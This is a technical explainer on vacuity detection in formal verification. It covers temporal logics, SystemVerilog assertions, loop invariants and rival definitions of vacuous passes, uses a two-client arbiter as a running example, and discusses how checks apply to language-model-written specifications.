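# Vacuity detection for AI-written specifications, assertions and loop invariants

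## Properties, assertions, invariants and what a pass tells us

Vacuity detection is a family of automatic tests used in formal verification to find cases where a design satisfies a property for a reason unrelated to what the property's author wanted to check. For example, an arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several clients may use a shared resource such as a memory bus. Suppose an arbiter has two clients, and an engineer wants to prove that it eventually grants every request from client 2. In this version of the chip, however, someone has tied client 2's request line to zero, perhaps because the product has only one client, or perhaps by mistake. The engineer runs a model checker, a program that exhaustively checks whether every behaviour of a finite-state design satisfies a property. It correctly reports that the property holds, because client 2 never makes a request that the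 arbiter could fail to grant. The opposite property, that the arbiter never grants a request from client 2, passes for the same reason.

Verification engineers call this a vacuous pass, and they have had automatic tests for it since the 1990s. These tests matter more now that language models write properties for hardware and software, and can write them faster than anyone can read them.

### The arbiter as states and transitions

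A model checker treats a design as a finite set of states with transitions between them. A state assigns a value to each of the design's signals, and a transition is a change that can happen in one clock tick. Suppose the arbiter uses fixed priority. If client 1 is requesting, it gets the grant at the next tick. Client 2 gets the grant only if it is requesting and client 1 is not. If req1 and req2 are the request lines and gnt1 and gnt2 are the grant lines, the next value of gnt1 is req1, and the next value of gnt2 is "req2 and not req1".

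Four one-bit signals have 16 possible states. If the arbiter starts from reset, with all four signals at zero, and both clients can raise and drop their requests freely, 12 of those states are reachable. The other four, in which both grants are high at once, never occur. *Property Checking with SystemVerilog Assertions*, a guide from the verification tool maker YosysHQ, explains that an assertion holds when it is true in every state the design can reach from its initial state, so unreachable states don't count in a proof. Tying req2 to zero cuts the reachable states from 12 to four, and client 2 is not requesting in any of them.

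The property fails on the arbiter with both clients connected, and the checker returns a counterexample. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) describes the counterexamples from JasperGold, a commercial checker, as lists of the inputs at every clock cycle, from reset to a state where the assertion fails. In the arbiter's trace, both clients raise their requests one tick after reset and never drop them, client 1 holds the grant from the following tick onwards, and client 2 waits forever. The wait is infinite, but the design stays in a single repeating state, so the checker can print the trace as a few steps followed by a loop. The tied-off line therefore made the check pointless and also hid a real fault, which shows up as soon as someone connects a second client.

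On a large design, a checker may also run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample, because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of conceivable states. Sometimes it can still produce a bounded proof, which rules out a violation within a certain number of cycles after reset but not in later ones.

### Temporal operators

"Eventually" and "never" are statements about time, and ordinary logic has no symbols for them. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, adds operators that describe a single execution as an endless sequence of states. The starvation trace above can serve for the examples:

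- X p means that p holds at the next step. When both clients have just raised their requests, X gnt1 is true, because client 1 has the grant one tick later.
- F p means that p holds now or at some later step. From reset, F gnt1 is true of the trace.
- G p means that p holds now and at every later step. G ¬gnt2 is true of the trace, since client 2 never gets anything.

A design satisfies an LTL formula when the formula is true of every execution that starts from reset. The arbiter property is G(req2 → F gnt2), which means that whenever client 2 is requesting, it receives a grant at that step or later.

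Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, describes all possible futures together, as a tree that branches wherever the inputs could go more than one way. Each temporal operator in CTL comes with a letter for the branches: A for all of them, E for at least one. AG p means that p holds at every state on every branch, which from reset amounts to every reachable state. The connected arbiter satisfies AG ¬(gnt1 ∧ gnt2), because no reachable state has both grants high. AF p means that p comes about sooner or later on every branch. AF gnt1 is false at reset, since on one branch client 1 never asks. In CTL the arbiter property reads

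AG(req2 → AF gnt2)

and the loophole is in the arrow. It is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is true whenever its left-hand side is false. On the chip with the tied-off line the left-hand side is false in all four reachable states, so the checker never has to look at whether a grant arrives.

Engineers also sort properties into safety and liveness properties. A safety property rules out something bad, such as both grants at once. A liveness property, such as the arbiter property, requires that something good eventually happens. YosysHQ points out that a design can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. For example, an arbiter that never granted anything would pass the check on double grants.

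### The same property as a hardware assertion

Few hardware engineers write CTL by hand. Most use SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA), the assertion part of the SystemVerilog hardware language; in a survey of language models in hardware verification, Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, put its share at about 80% of the projects that verify with assertions. The arbiter property in SVA is

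```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
    req2 |=> s_eventually gnt2);
```

The opening makes the tool evaluate the property at each rising clock edge and suspend it during reset. The rest is an implication, with `req2` as the antecedent (the "if" part) and `s_eventually gnt2` as the consequent (the "then" part). The prefix `s_` marks a strong operator, which requires that the grant actually come.

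SVA has two implication operators. With the overlapping form, `|->`, the tool starts checking the consequent on the same clock tick on which the antecedent finishes matching. With the non-overlapping form, `|=>`, it starts one tick later. Doulos' *SystemVerilog Assertions Tutorial* explains that `a |=> b` is basically `a ##1 1 |-> b`, where `##1` means "one tick later" and the constant 1 is always true. The choice of operator can change the verdict. The arbiter answers client 1 with a delay of one tick, so a checker proves `req1 |=> gnt1` and refutes `req1 |-> gnt1` with a trace in which client 1 raises its request for the first time. The choice also makes a small difference when translating from CTL. AG(req2 → AF gnt2) accepts a grant on the same tick as the request, so its exact counterpart uses `|->`. With `|=>`, a grant left over from an earlier request cannot satisfy the property on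 the same tick as the new request.

Neither arrow closes the loophole. If the antecedent never matches, Doulos notes, the implication "succeeds vacuously".

The keyword in front of a property determines how the tool uses it. `assert` requires the design to satisfy the property. `assume` makes the property a constraint on the inputs, which the tool accepts without checking. `cover` makes the tool search for one execution where the property is true, so `cover property (req2)` succeeds on the connected arbiter and fails on the one with the tied-off line.

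### Loop invariants

Software verifiers meet a related problem in loops. A loop may run any number of times, so a verifier cannot go through the iterations one by one. It needs a loop invariant, a condition on the program's variables that stays true however often the loop has run. Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, set out the requirements for a loop "while B do S", where p is what holds before the loop (the precondition) and q is what the programmer wants to hold after it (the postcondition). An invariant I must meet three conditions:

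- Initiation: p ⇒ I. The invariant holds on entry to the loop.
- Consecution: {I ∧ B} S {I}. If the invariant and the loop condition hold before an iteration, the invariant holds after it.
- Sufficiency: I ∧ ¬B ⇒ q. When the loop stops, the invariant and the exit condition together give the postcondition.

Their example starts with x = 0 and y = 100. As long as y is above zero, the loop adds 3 to x and takes 5 from y, and the postcondition is x > y. The invariant 5x + 3y = 300 does the job. It holds at the start, since 5·0 + 3·100 = 300. Each iteration adds 15 to the sum and takes 15 away again. At the exit y is zero or less, so 5x is at least 300, x is at least 60, and x is greater than y. Three other candidates for the same loop each miss exactly one condition:

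| Candidate | Holds on entry | Every iteration preserves it | Gives x > y at the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x + 3y = 300 | yes | yes | yes |
| x > y | no | yes | yes |
| y > 0 or x > y | yes | no | yes |
| y ≤ 100 | yes | yes | no |

The candidate "y > 0 or x > y" is true whenever a real run reaches the top of the loop, but it fails the preservation check because that check covers every state that satisfies the candidate, including states that no run reaches. For example, one iteration from x = −100 and y = 3 makes it false. The candidate y ≤ 100 is closer to a vacuous pass, because a verifier will confirm that it is true but it contributes nothing to the proof.

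Language models produce invariants of this last kind. In an example from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), ChatGPT-4o proposed invariants for a loop that runs while j < m, but they gave j only a lower bound. When the loop exits, j is known to be at least m but could be greater, so the assertion after the loop does not follow. Adding j ≤ m would guarantee that j = m at the exit.

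Papers use these terms differently. Pinto and colleagues call an invariant inductive, or correct, when it meets initiation and consecution, while *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) reserves "inductive" for one that meets all three conditions. *BALI* (2026), a paper on invariants for loops with branches, uses "termination" for what the other two call sufficiency, although meeting that condition doesn't show that the loop ends. For a loop that never ends, such as "while true", the exit condition is false, so any postcondition follows from it, which is the same loophole as in the arbiter example.

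### Who writes the property, and what "proven" compares

Until recently, people wrote these properties by hand, or specialised tools mined them from code and execution traces. Language models now write them from English documents, code, or both, and a verifier checks the result. In an early study, *(Security) Assertions by Large Language Models*, Kande, Pearce and colleagues (2023) gave a commercial model comments such as "assert that the data is not changed if the lock is set" and asked for the SVA. Newer systems run the model's assertions through a formal tool. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues have a model write assertions from a specification, with an excerpt of the design's source code to supply signal names and enabling conditions, and pass them to JasperGold, which returns "proven", "counterexample" or "undetermined" for each. In *From Language to Logic*, Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar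 (2026) feed JasperGold's results back to the model, which may revise its assertions over up to three rounds. For loop invariants, the same arrangement is called "generate-and-verify". Pinto and colleagues use the verifier to check separately whether the candidate invariant holds and whether the postcondition follows if the candidate is assumed, and each check returns true, false or unknown.

In all these systems, the verifier checks a design against a property. It is not given the intended requirement, so "proven" means only that no reachable behaviour of the design violates the property. The property may still not express that requirement.

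A model that reads the connected arbiter's source code could well write `req1 && req2 |=> !gnt2`, which means that when both clients request access, client 2 gets no grant at the next tick. A checker will prove it non-vacuously, because both clients can make requests at once. But the assertion copies the rule that starves client 2 into the specification. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues guard against this by taking the required behaviour only from the specification. *SpecAlign* (2026), which labels assertions by their agreement with the written specification, found 46 that JasperGold had proved but its own labels marked as contradicting the specification.

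A vacuity test that checks only antecedents can also give different results for logically equivalent formulas. The reference assertion that Kande and colleagues wrote for their lockable register reverses the order of the English: "if the data has changed since the last tick, then the lock was off at the last tick." The forward version, "if the lock was on at the last tick, then the data has not changed," holds in exactly the same designs. In a faulty design whose register can never change, the antecedent of the backward version is never true, but the antecedent of the forward version becomes true whenever somebody sets the lock. The test would therefore flag the backward version but not the forward one.

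A counterexample does not show what the author meant either. The design may be wrong, or the assertion may be, for instance because it sets a tighter time limit than the specification does. But the engineer has a trace to compare with the specification step by step. A "proven" result comes with no trace, and it looks the same on the chip with the tied-off request line as on an arbiter that serves both its clients.

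## The definition of a vacuous pass and the test for it

To test a pass for vacuity, an engineer makes the property harder to satisfy and runs the model checker again. If the harder property also passes, some part of the original made no difference to the result. If it fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a trace where the part under test matters. Software can do both steps automatically because neither requires knowing what the author meant.

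### From antecedent failure to a general definition

Beatty and Bryant (1994), in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology*, verified an existing 16-bit microprocessor with a symbolic simulator, a program that runs a circuit on symbols standing for many input values at once. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, credit Beatty and Bryant with the problem's original name, "antecedent failure". The name fits the tied-off arbiter, where the antecedent is never true because client 2 never makes a request.

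Properties that are not implications, and so have no antecedent that could fail, can also pass for poor reasons. For example, AG ¬(gnt1 ∧ gnt2) bans double grants. On the tied-off chip gnt2 is always low, so this property passes whatever gnt1 does.

In 1997 Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, published a definition that covers both cases. A journal version followed in 2001. In the usual notation, M ⊨ φ means that the design M satisfies the formula φ, and φ[ψ ← χ] is the formula φ with χ in place of ψ. The definition is then:

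A model M satisfies a formula φ vacuously if M satisfies φ and φ has a subformula ψ that can be replaced with any formula χ such that M still satisfies the result.

A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a complete formula. The arbiter property AG(req2 → AF gnt2) contains the subformulas req2, gnt2, AF gnt2 and the whole implication. On the tied-off chip, AF gnt2 meets the definition because req2 is never high, so the property passes whatever replaces AF gnt2. For example, it passes with AG ¬gnt2, which changes its meaning to say that client 2 never gets a grant once it has made a request. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that in such a case the environment alone guarantees the property, so any arbiter connected to the same clients would pass.

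They call this notion syntactic vacuity, since it depends on swapping pieces of the written formula.

### Why one replacement is enough

Taken literally, the definition requires infinitely many checks, one for each replacement χ. If the subformula occurs only once, one check is enough. That check replaces the subformula with the constant false if it has positive polarity, and with the constant true if it has negative polarity. Ball and Kupferman call this "the most challenging replacement" in *Vacuity in Testing*. A design that satisfies the property with this replacement satisfies it with any other.

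A subformula has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations and negative polarity if it is under an odd number. The left-hand side of an implication counts as being under one negation, because a → b is short for ¬a ∨ b. In the arbiter property, req2 is therefore negative, while gnt2 and AF gnt2 are positive. In AG ¬(gnt1 ∧ gnt2), both grant signals are negative.

The reason why one constant can stand in for every formula is easiest to see with sets of states. Write Sat(φ) for the set of states in which φ is true. No state satisfies false and every state satisfies true, so for any formula χ

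Sat(false) ⊆ Sat(χ) ⊆ Sat(true).

Now follow the replacement upwards through the formula, one operator at a time. "And", "or" and the temporal operators G, F and X, with either path letter, all preserve the inclusion. Take AF as an example. If every state that satisfies p also satisfies q, then any state from which p is bound to come about is also one from which q is bound to come about, so Sat(AF p) ⊆ Sat(AF q). Logicians call such operators monotonic. Negation turns the inclusion around, because the fewer states satisfy p, the more satisfy ¬p, and a second negation turns it back. For a positive ψ the result at the top of the formula is

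Sat(φ[ψ ← false]) ⊆ Sat(φ[ψ ← χ]) for every χ,

and for a negative ψ the same line holds with true in place of false.

A design satisfies a formula when its initial state belongs to the formula's set. If the initial state belongs to the set on the left, it also belongs to the set on the right for every χ, so the pass is vacuous. If it does not belong to the set on the left, replacing ψ with the constant breaks the property, so ψ does affect the result. For a subformula that occurs once, the test therefore flags every pass that is vacuous under the definition and no others. Taking ψ itself as χ also shows that the strengthened formula implies the original one.

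The argument works only if every operator above the subformula has a known direction, meaning that making an operand true in more states can only add to the states where the result is true, or can only remove some. Exclusive or has no such direction. It is true when exactly one of its two sides is true, so making one side true in more states can make the result true in some of them and false in others. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) forbids replacements underneath an exclusive or. This restriction matters for hardware, where engineers often compare signals, because "these two bits are equal" is a negated exclusive or. A subformula that appears several times, with both polarities, causes a similar difficulty, and later definitions of vacuity differ in how they treat it.

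### The test on the arbiter

To test AF gnt2 on the tied-off chip, the tool notes that it is positive and puts false in its place:

AG(req2 → AF gnt2) becomes AG(req2 → false), which is the same as AG(¬req2).

An implication with false on the right is true only where its left side is false, so the new property means that client 2 never makes a request. The model checker finds req2 low in all four reachable states and returns a pass. The original pass was therefore vacuous and did not depend on the part of the property about grants.

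Next, the engineer frees the request line. The property then fails on the existing arbiter because client 2 can starve, so there is no pass to test. Suppose she responds by reversing the priorities, so that the next value of gnt2 is req2 and the next value of gnt1 is "req1 and not req2". Client 1 can now starve, but the property does not mention client 1. The property holds on the new design because client 2 gets a grant one tick after every request. This time AG(¬req2) fails, with a counterexample that starts at reset and has client 2 raise its request one tick later.

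Beer and colleagues called a trace of this kind an interesting witness. The request must occur in it, because the trace violates AG(¬req2). The design satisfies the original property on every execution, so a grant must follow however the trace continues. In this design, it arrives at the next tick. The engineer can judge whether the request and grant are the events she had in mind. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, observe that most model checkers offer no such witness when a property holds.

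The same procedure works for the other parts of the property:

| Part replaced | Polarity | Strengthened property | Request line tied to zero | Line free, client 2 has priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF gnt2 | positive | AG ¬req2 | holds | fails |
| gnt2 | positive | AG ¬req2 | holds | fails |
| req2 | negative | AG AF gnt2 | fails | fails |
| req2 → AF gnt2 | positive | AG false | fails | fails |

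In the third row, AG AF gnt2 means that client 2 keeps getting grants forever, whether or not it asks. That is false on both chips, so the condition "if client 2 is requesting" affects the result even where the pass is vacuous. The pass still counts as vacuous there because one vacuous part is enough.

On the new design, a single execution shows that both signals matter. Client 2 requests once, gets its grant and never requests again. The one request violates AG ¬req2, and the lack of later grants violates AG AF gnt2. Other designs may need separate executions for different parts of the formula. For example, no single execution would violate both formulas if a design either served client 2 constantly or never served it, depending on a choice made at reset, and client 2 made requests only in the first case.

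A property can pass the test and still be weaker than what the design guarantees. On the new design, the grant always comes at the next tick, so the stronger property AG(req2 → AX gnt2) also holds. The table does not show this because the test only substitutes true or false. Purandare and Somenzi suggest replacing operators as well. A tool could then, for example, try AF where the author wrote EF and report that the property passes in the stronger form.

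### Which parts to test, and at what cost

The IBM team kept the test fast by replacing only one subformula in each property. Their method applies to a subset of CTL they called w-ACTL, which uses only the path quantifier A and in which at most one side of each "and", "or" or "until" counts as interesting. Every such property has a unique smallest interesting subformula, which the tool replaces with false. In AG(req2 → AF gnt2), that subformula is on the grant side. The strengthened formula is never more complex than the original, so checking a property for vacuity takes about as much computation as checking the property itself, and often much less.

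Kupferman and Vardi, in a 1999 conference paper and its 2003 journal version, extended the method to CTL\*, a logic that includes both CTL and LTL, and dropped the restriction to interesting subformulas. Any part of the property may have no effect on whether it holds, so a tool has to test every part, which takes about one extra model-checking run per part.

Some of these runs are unnecessary, so Purandare and Somenzi replace only the leaves of the formula, the individual signals. Replacing a larger subformula always gives a property at least as strong as replacing one of the signals inside it, so if every replacement of a signal makes the property fail, every larger replacement will too. But there can still be many signals, particularly when the tool breaks multi-bit values into single bits. In their experiments, the passing properties needed about six replacements each on average, and two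 properties of one model needed 260 between them. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the property's length, because a property with twice as many signals needs twice as many runs, each on a formula twice as long.

They reduced the cost by checking the original and all its variants in one pass from the leaves of the formula to the root. At each operator, the set of states for a variant either contains the set for the original or lies inside it, so the tool can use one as a starting point for calculating the other. If a strengthened variant holds in every initial state, the original must hold there too, so the tool can skip checking it. In most of their experiments, the full vacuity check took about as long as ordinary model checking, and occasionally it was faster.

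Other researchers tried to avoid extra runs by detecting vacuity from the proof the model checker had already found. On the tied-off chip, the proof of the arbiter property is essentially a list of the four reachable states, with req2 low in each. The proof doesn't involve grants, and a tool that keeps it can detect this without checking a second formula. Kedar Namjoshi took this approach in *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004). He argued that vacuity is fundamentally a defect in the checker's justification for its answer, that existing definitions were too broad by that standard, and that a narrower one would be easier to check.

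Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, applied a similar test to bounded model checking. A bounded checker translates "there is a counterexample of at most k steps" into a formula in propositional logic and passes it to a solver. When no counterexample exists, the solver can return a resolution proof, a chain of inferences from pieces of the formula to a contradiction. If the proof uses none of the pieces that encode some part of the property, that part did not affect the result.

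Simmonds and colleagues describe their three methods as partial, and a method that reads a single proof could miss an irrelevant signal. On the tied-off chip, for example, the replacement test finds gnt1 irrelevant to the ban on double grants, because gnt2 is low in all four states. But a checker's proof might rely on gnt1 being low in two of the states and on gnt2 being low only in the other two. A tool that looked only at which signals that proof used would find both and report nothing.

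Engineers also run properties in simulation, where a pass covers only the inputs tested. Ball and Kupferman distinguish two reasons for a vacuous pass in this setting. Under strong vacuity, part of the property is irrelevant on every input, as on the tied-off chip, and someone should re-examine the design or the property. Under weak vacuity, it is irrelevant only on the inputs in the test suite. For example, a suite in which client 2 never makes a request would pass the arbiter property on the original, starving arbiter, even with both clients connected. The remedy in that case would be more tests. Each simulation run is a single execution, so checking for vacuity in simulation is much easier than checking for it on a whole design. For subformulas that occur once, the check takes time polynomial in the size of the property and the tests.

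### How often vacuous passes occur

The best-known figure for how often specifications pass vacuously comes from the IBM team's 1997 paper. In the team's experience, "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first formal verification runs on a new hardware design, and such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. Two later pairs of researchers, Ball and Kupferman, and Gurfinkel and Chechik, quote the sentence as evidence that vacuity is a serious matter in practice.

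The sentence comes from people who did this work daily at a large chip maker, so it carries some weight. But it does not give the number of designs or properties behind the 20%, and the team was introducing its own method. The figure also applies to first runs, when the constraints on a new design's inputs are often still rough. The word "always" looks too strong. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, mentions studies in which verifiers did not regard every vacuity in a practical application as a problem, and Shoham Ben-David also co-wrote the 1997 paper.

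Purandare and Somenzi's study has counts. They ran their algorithm in VIS, an academic model checker, on 588 properties of 88 models. Of these properties 470 passed, and the tool generated 2,880 strengthened versions of them. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened versions that also passed | 547 of 2,880 | 19% |
| Properties with at least one vacuous part | 100 of 588 | 17% |
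| Models with at least one such property | 35 of 88 | 40% |

Only a property that passes can pass vacuously, so the fairest rate is probably 100 out of 470 passing properties, or 21%. This is close to IBM's figure, but the two rates measure different things, because Purandare and Somenzi replaced every signal, whereas the IBM method replaces one subformula per property. When they ran the IBM method on the 411 properties it applies to, it flagged 34, or 8%. A lower rate than IBM's would not be surprising if most of the models were established examples whose worst mistakes had already been fixed.

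The 547 vacuous passes are also unevenly spread, with 375 of them in six models. Four of the models appear, from their names and identical results, to be versions of one Ethernet example. The study is good evidence that thorough checking finds a lot that the single replacement misses. It is weaker evidence about the rate of vacuous passes on a new industrial design. The IBM sentence is vague but more directly relevant to that rate.

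A floating-point multiplier that comes with VIS gives a better idea of what the extra findings are worth. Its properties mostly have the form "if p holds now, then q holds three ticks later". The IBM method reduces each of these to "p never holds", finds that p does hold in the first tick of some execution, and reports no problem. One property requires that whenever an operation starts with two valid inputs, the output is valid, where "valid" excludes certain very small numbers that the model does not support. For this property, 20 of the 24 replacements passed. Purandare and Somenzi investigated them and found that nothing in the model's environment assigned a value to the multiplier's start input, and that an overflow could make the top bit of the exponent wrong. They also found that the output is valid in every reachable state, so the whole "if" part of the property was redundant.

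A second model tracks the minimum and maximum of a stream of numbers. The check found no fault in the design, but it led to a stronger property. The original property described what may happen after a reset, and it identified the reset state by requiring every bit of the minimum to be 1 and every bit of the maximum to be 0. The stronger property checks only the top bit of each, which is enough to identify the reset state.

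Purandare and Somenzi regard the third case as noise. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in sharing resources, neighbours at a round table share chopsticks, and the property is that no two of them hold the same chopstick. The model encodes each philosopher's state in two bits, one for each hand. The property is written in terms of whole states, such as "holding the right chopstick" or "holding both", and the tool reported that it could be rewritten using only the bits for the hands concerned. The two versions are equivalent, so the rewriting would improve nothing. One dining-philosophers model produced 40 of the 547 vacuous passes from a single property. Purandare and Somenzi still judge that most vacuous passes led to better verification, but they do not say how many of the 100 properties concealed an actual bug.

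### What commercial tools check by default

The vacuity check that hardware engineers usually meet is narrower than the definitions above. Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip*, a 2017 guide to vacuous proofs in its Questa PropCheck tool, calls a proof vacuous when the antecedent, the left-hand side of the implication, can never be true. Tools such as PropCheck often flag these properties as soon as the analysis starts. For an assertion of the form `a |-> c`, this check is the replacement test with false in place of `c`, since `a |-> false` holds only if `a` never matches. An engineer can run the same check by hand with `cover property (a)`, and any trace the tool returns is the interesting witness.

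Siemens lists three causes of an unreachable antecedent. First, the property may contradict itself, typically by combining a signal with its own complement, which is hard to notice when the signal has different names in different parts of the design. Second, the input constraints may rule the antecedent out. Third, the design may not match the specification. Siemens gives the example of a traffic light that is specified to go straight from red to green. The engineer has received a European version of the controller, which shows yellow in between, so an assertion whose antecedent is a direct change from red to green will never trigger. To separate the causes, Siemens recommends removing all the constraints and running the tool again. Any property that is still vacuous either contradicts itself or does not match the design.

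A check on the antecedent cannot find an idle part anywhere else in the property. On the original arbiter, with both clients connected and client 1 first, consider

```
req1 && !gnt2 |=> gnt1
```

which means that if client 1 requests while client 2 does not hold the grant, client 1 gets the grant at the next tick. The antecedent is easy to reach, so the assertion passes the default check. The full test also replaces gnt2, which stands under two negations and is therefore positive, with false. The result is `req1 |=> gnt1`, and this holds too, because client 1 gets the grant after every request, whoever held it before. The condition on gnt2 is unnecessary, and it leaves the assertion weaker than it looks. If someone later changed the arbiter so that client 1 had to wait whenever client 2 held the grant, the assertion would still pass, and the default check would still find its antecedent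 reachable.

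## Rival definitions, and vacuous passes that are no fault

The replacement test requires the part under test to have a single polarity, but a signal that occurs twice may have both. Neither true nor false is then the hardest replacement, and researchers have proposed several definitions of vacuity that can give different results for the same pass. Engineers also have the more basic complaint that many of the passes flagged under these definitions are harmless.

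### A signal that occurs twice

Suppose an engineer wants to confirm that the arbiter's present state always settles whether client 1 will hold the grant at the next tick. In CTL this is

AG((AX gnt1) ∨ (AX ¬gnt1)).

The property requires that, in every reachable state, gnt1 is either high in all possible next states or low in all of them. The original arbiter satisfies this because the next value of gnt1 is the present value of req1. The same property fails for req1, which client 1 can raise or drop at any time, so the property does constrain gnt1.

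Replacing both occurrences of gnt1 with true turns the left half into AX true, which holds everywhere. Replacing both with false turns the right half into AX ¬false, which is equivalent to AX true. Both versions pass on every design, so a tool that tried only the two constants would always report gnt1 as irrelevant. Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss this formula with a signal p and argue that no reasonable definition should make it vacuous in p, because the values of p in the next states decide whether it holds.

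The original IBM definition, applied to both occurrences together, correctly classifies the arbiter's pass as non-vacuous in gnt1, because it allows any formula as a replacement and replacing gnt1 with req1 breaks the property. But it goes wrong on AG(p → AX p), which means that once p is high it stays high. In a design with a single state that loops back to itself, with p high, any CTL formula χ is either true at every tick or false at every tick. AG(χ → AX χ) therefore holds for every χ, and the pass is vacuous in p under the definition. If we add an unrelated signal q that goes up and down freely, replacing p with q breaks the property, because q can be high at one tick and low at the next. The pass is then no longer vacuous in p, even though p and the property haven't changed.

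Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, gave the linear-time version of this example, p → X p. They also found that the verdict can depend on which operators the logic has. Their second example is X q → XX q, on a design where p is high only at the first tick and q is high at every tick after it. Nothing changes from the second tick on, so any LTL formula about the present and future has a constant truth value from that point. Replacing q with such a formula therefore never breaks the property. But if the logic also has an operator for "at the previous step", q can be replaced with "p held at the previous step". The property then becomes p → X p, which is false on this design. A team could therefore change the verdict by moving to a property language with more operators.

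The first defect can also affect everyday runs. Before checking a property, model checkers often remove logic that cannot affect it. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that under the syntactic definition, this removal can change whether a pass counts as vacuous.

### Trace vacuity

Armoni and colleagues' remedy is to replace the part with a new signal x instead of with other formulas. The signal may be true or false at each step of an execution, in any pattern. If M satisfies φ, a subformula ψ is irrelevant when

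M ⊨ ∀x φ[ψ ← x],

where x ranges over all sets of positions along the trace, and x takes the place of every occurrence of ψ. For G(p → X p), a pattern that is high at reset and low at the next tick breaks the property. This is so with or without q in the design, and whatever operators the logic has, so both defects disappear.

To run the check, a tool adds x to the design as an unconstrained input, replaces ψ with x in the property, and calls the model checker. If the new property passes, ψ made no difference to the result. The running time is that of ordinary LTL model checking with one more variable, which grows linearly with the size of the design and exponentially with the length of the property. The method also handles exclusive or, where even a single occurrence has no fixed polarity. Intel's property language, ForSpec, has such operators, which was one reason for the work.

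Armoni and colleagues also considered structure vacuity, in which x has a fixed value in each state of the design. They found it too easily satisfied. Checking it is also co-NP-complete in the size of the design, which makes it impractical because designs are much larger than properties. For the syntactic definition, they found no algorithm that handles parts with mixed polarity. When a part has only one polarity, all three definitions agree, and the older method of replacing the part with a constant is enough.

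Replacing every occurrence of a subformula together can miss vacuity that replacing a single occurrence finds. Armoni and colleagues give the property p ∧ G(q → p) on a design where q is never true, so the second p has no effect. Replacing both occurrences of p with a signal that is false at the first step still makes the property fail, so this check doesn't detect the vacuity. The property G(p → p) shows the opposite problem. It is true whatever p does, but replacing the first p with true gives G p, replacing the second with false gives G ¬p, and both can fail, so checking single occurrences can miss the vacuity. They therefore recommend checking both whole subformulas and single occurrences.

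This thoroughness can take a lot of time. On seven properties from real Intel processor designs, checking all the strengthened versions took between 1.06 and 26 times as long as proving the original property. For one property with 129 strengthened versions, the model checker timed out after almost 19 hours.

### Bisimulation vacuity

Trace vacuity was designed for linear-time properties, which describe one execution at a time. CTL properties describe branches, and for them the vacuity verdict can again depend on something irrelevant. For example, one design might have a single state that loops to itself, while another has two identical copies of that state, each of which can move to itself or to the other copy. Every move in one design has a match in the other, so the designs are bisimilar, and no CTL or CTL\* property holds in one and fails in the other.

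To check whether (AX p) ∨ (AX ¬p) is vacuous in p, we replace p with x. The one-state design has only one next state, and x is either true or false there, so the formula passes. In the two-state design, x can be true in one copy and false in the other, so the formula fails. The property is therefore vacuous in p only on the one-state design.

Gurfinkel and Chechik's bisimulation vacuity removes the difference. A part is irrelevant only if the property still holds however the part is set to true or false in each state, both in the given design and in every design bisimilar to it. Under this definition, (AX p) ∨ (AX ¬p) is not vacuous in p on either design. For LTL properties, bisimulation vacuity and trace vacuity coincide.

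In general, deciding bisimulation vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, so the time can grow exponentially with the length of the property. For CTL\* it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the exponent can itself grow exponentially. The problem is this hard even for the one-state design. If a property mentions only the signal p, that design satisfies it vacuously in p exactly when every possible design satisfies it, and deciding whether every design satisfies a property is known to be this hard.

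But ordinary model checking suffices in most cases engineers meet. If every occurrence of the part has the same polarity, substituting the constants is enough. If the part is only under "on all branches" quantifiers after negations are moved inwards to the signals, one run with a free signal x is enough. The design with x added contains every behaviour of any bisimilar design, so a property about all branches that holds in it also holds in every bisimilar design. Both formulas above are of this kind. The computationally harder case arises only when a part with mixed polarity is under an "on some branch" quantifier, and SVA has no such quantifier.

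The definition also gives predictable results when a tool simplifies the design. Removing unrelated logic leaves the verdict unchanged. Rougher simplifications add behaviours that the real design lacks. If a property about all branches passes vacuously on the rough model, it also passes vacuously on the real design. However, the rough model can hide vacuity, because the added behaviours may include a request that never occurs in the real design.

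### Regular vacuity

The signal x in the trace definition marks single moments, but SVA properties also contain sequences such as `req ##1 ack`, which describe stretches of time. In *Regular Vacuity*, Bustan, Flaisher and colleagues (2005) extended the definition to sequences, which they model as regular expressions. They replace a sequence with a variable y that stands for an arbitrary set of time intervals. The sequence is irrelevant if the property holds for every such set.

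One of their examples requires an acknowledgement exactly three cycles after a request. In SVA it could read

```
req ##2 1 |=> ack
```

A design that keeps `ack` high all the time passes, even though a pass suggests that the design acknowledges requests with accurate timing. Replacing the whole left-hand sequence with arbitrary intervals exposes this, because the property still holds.

In another example the idle part is only a piece of the sequence:

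```
req ##1 ack[->1] |=> grant
```

Here `ack[->1]` matches up to the first acknowledgement, and the grant must come one cycle later. Suppose the design ignores acknowledgements, raises the grant immediately after the request and leaves it high. Replacing the whole left-hand side breaks the property, since the grant is low before any request, so that test reports no vacuity. The property stays true when only `ack[->1]` is replaced, which shows that the acknowledgement has no influence.

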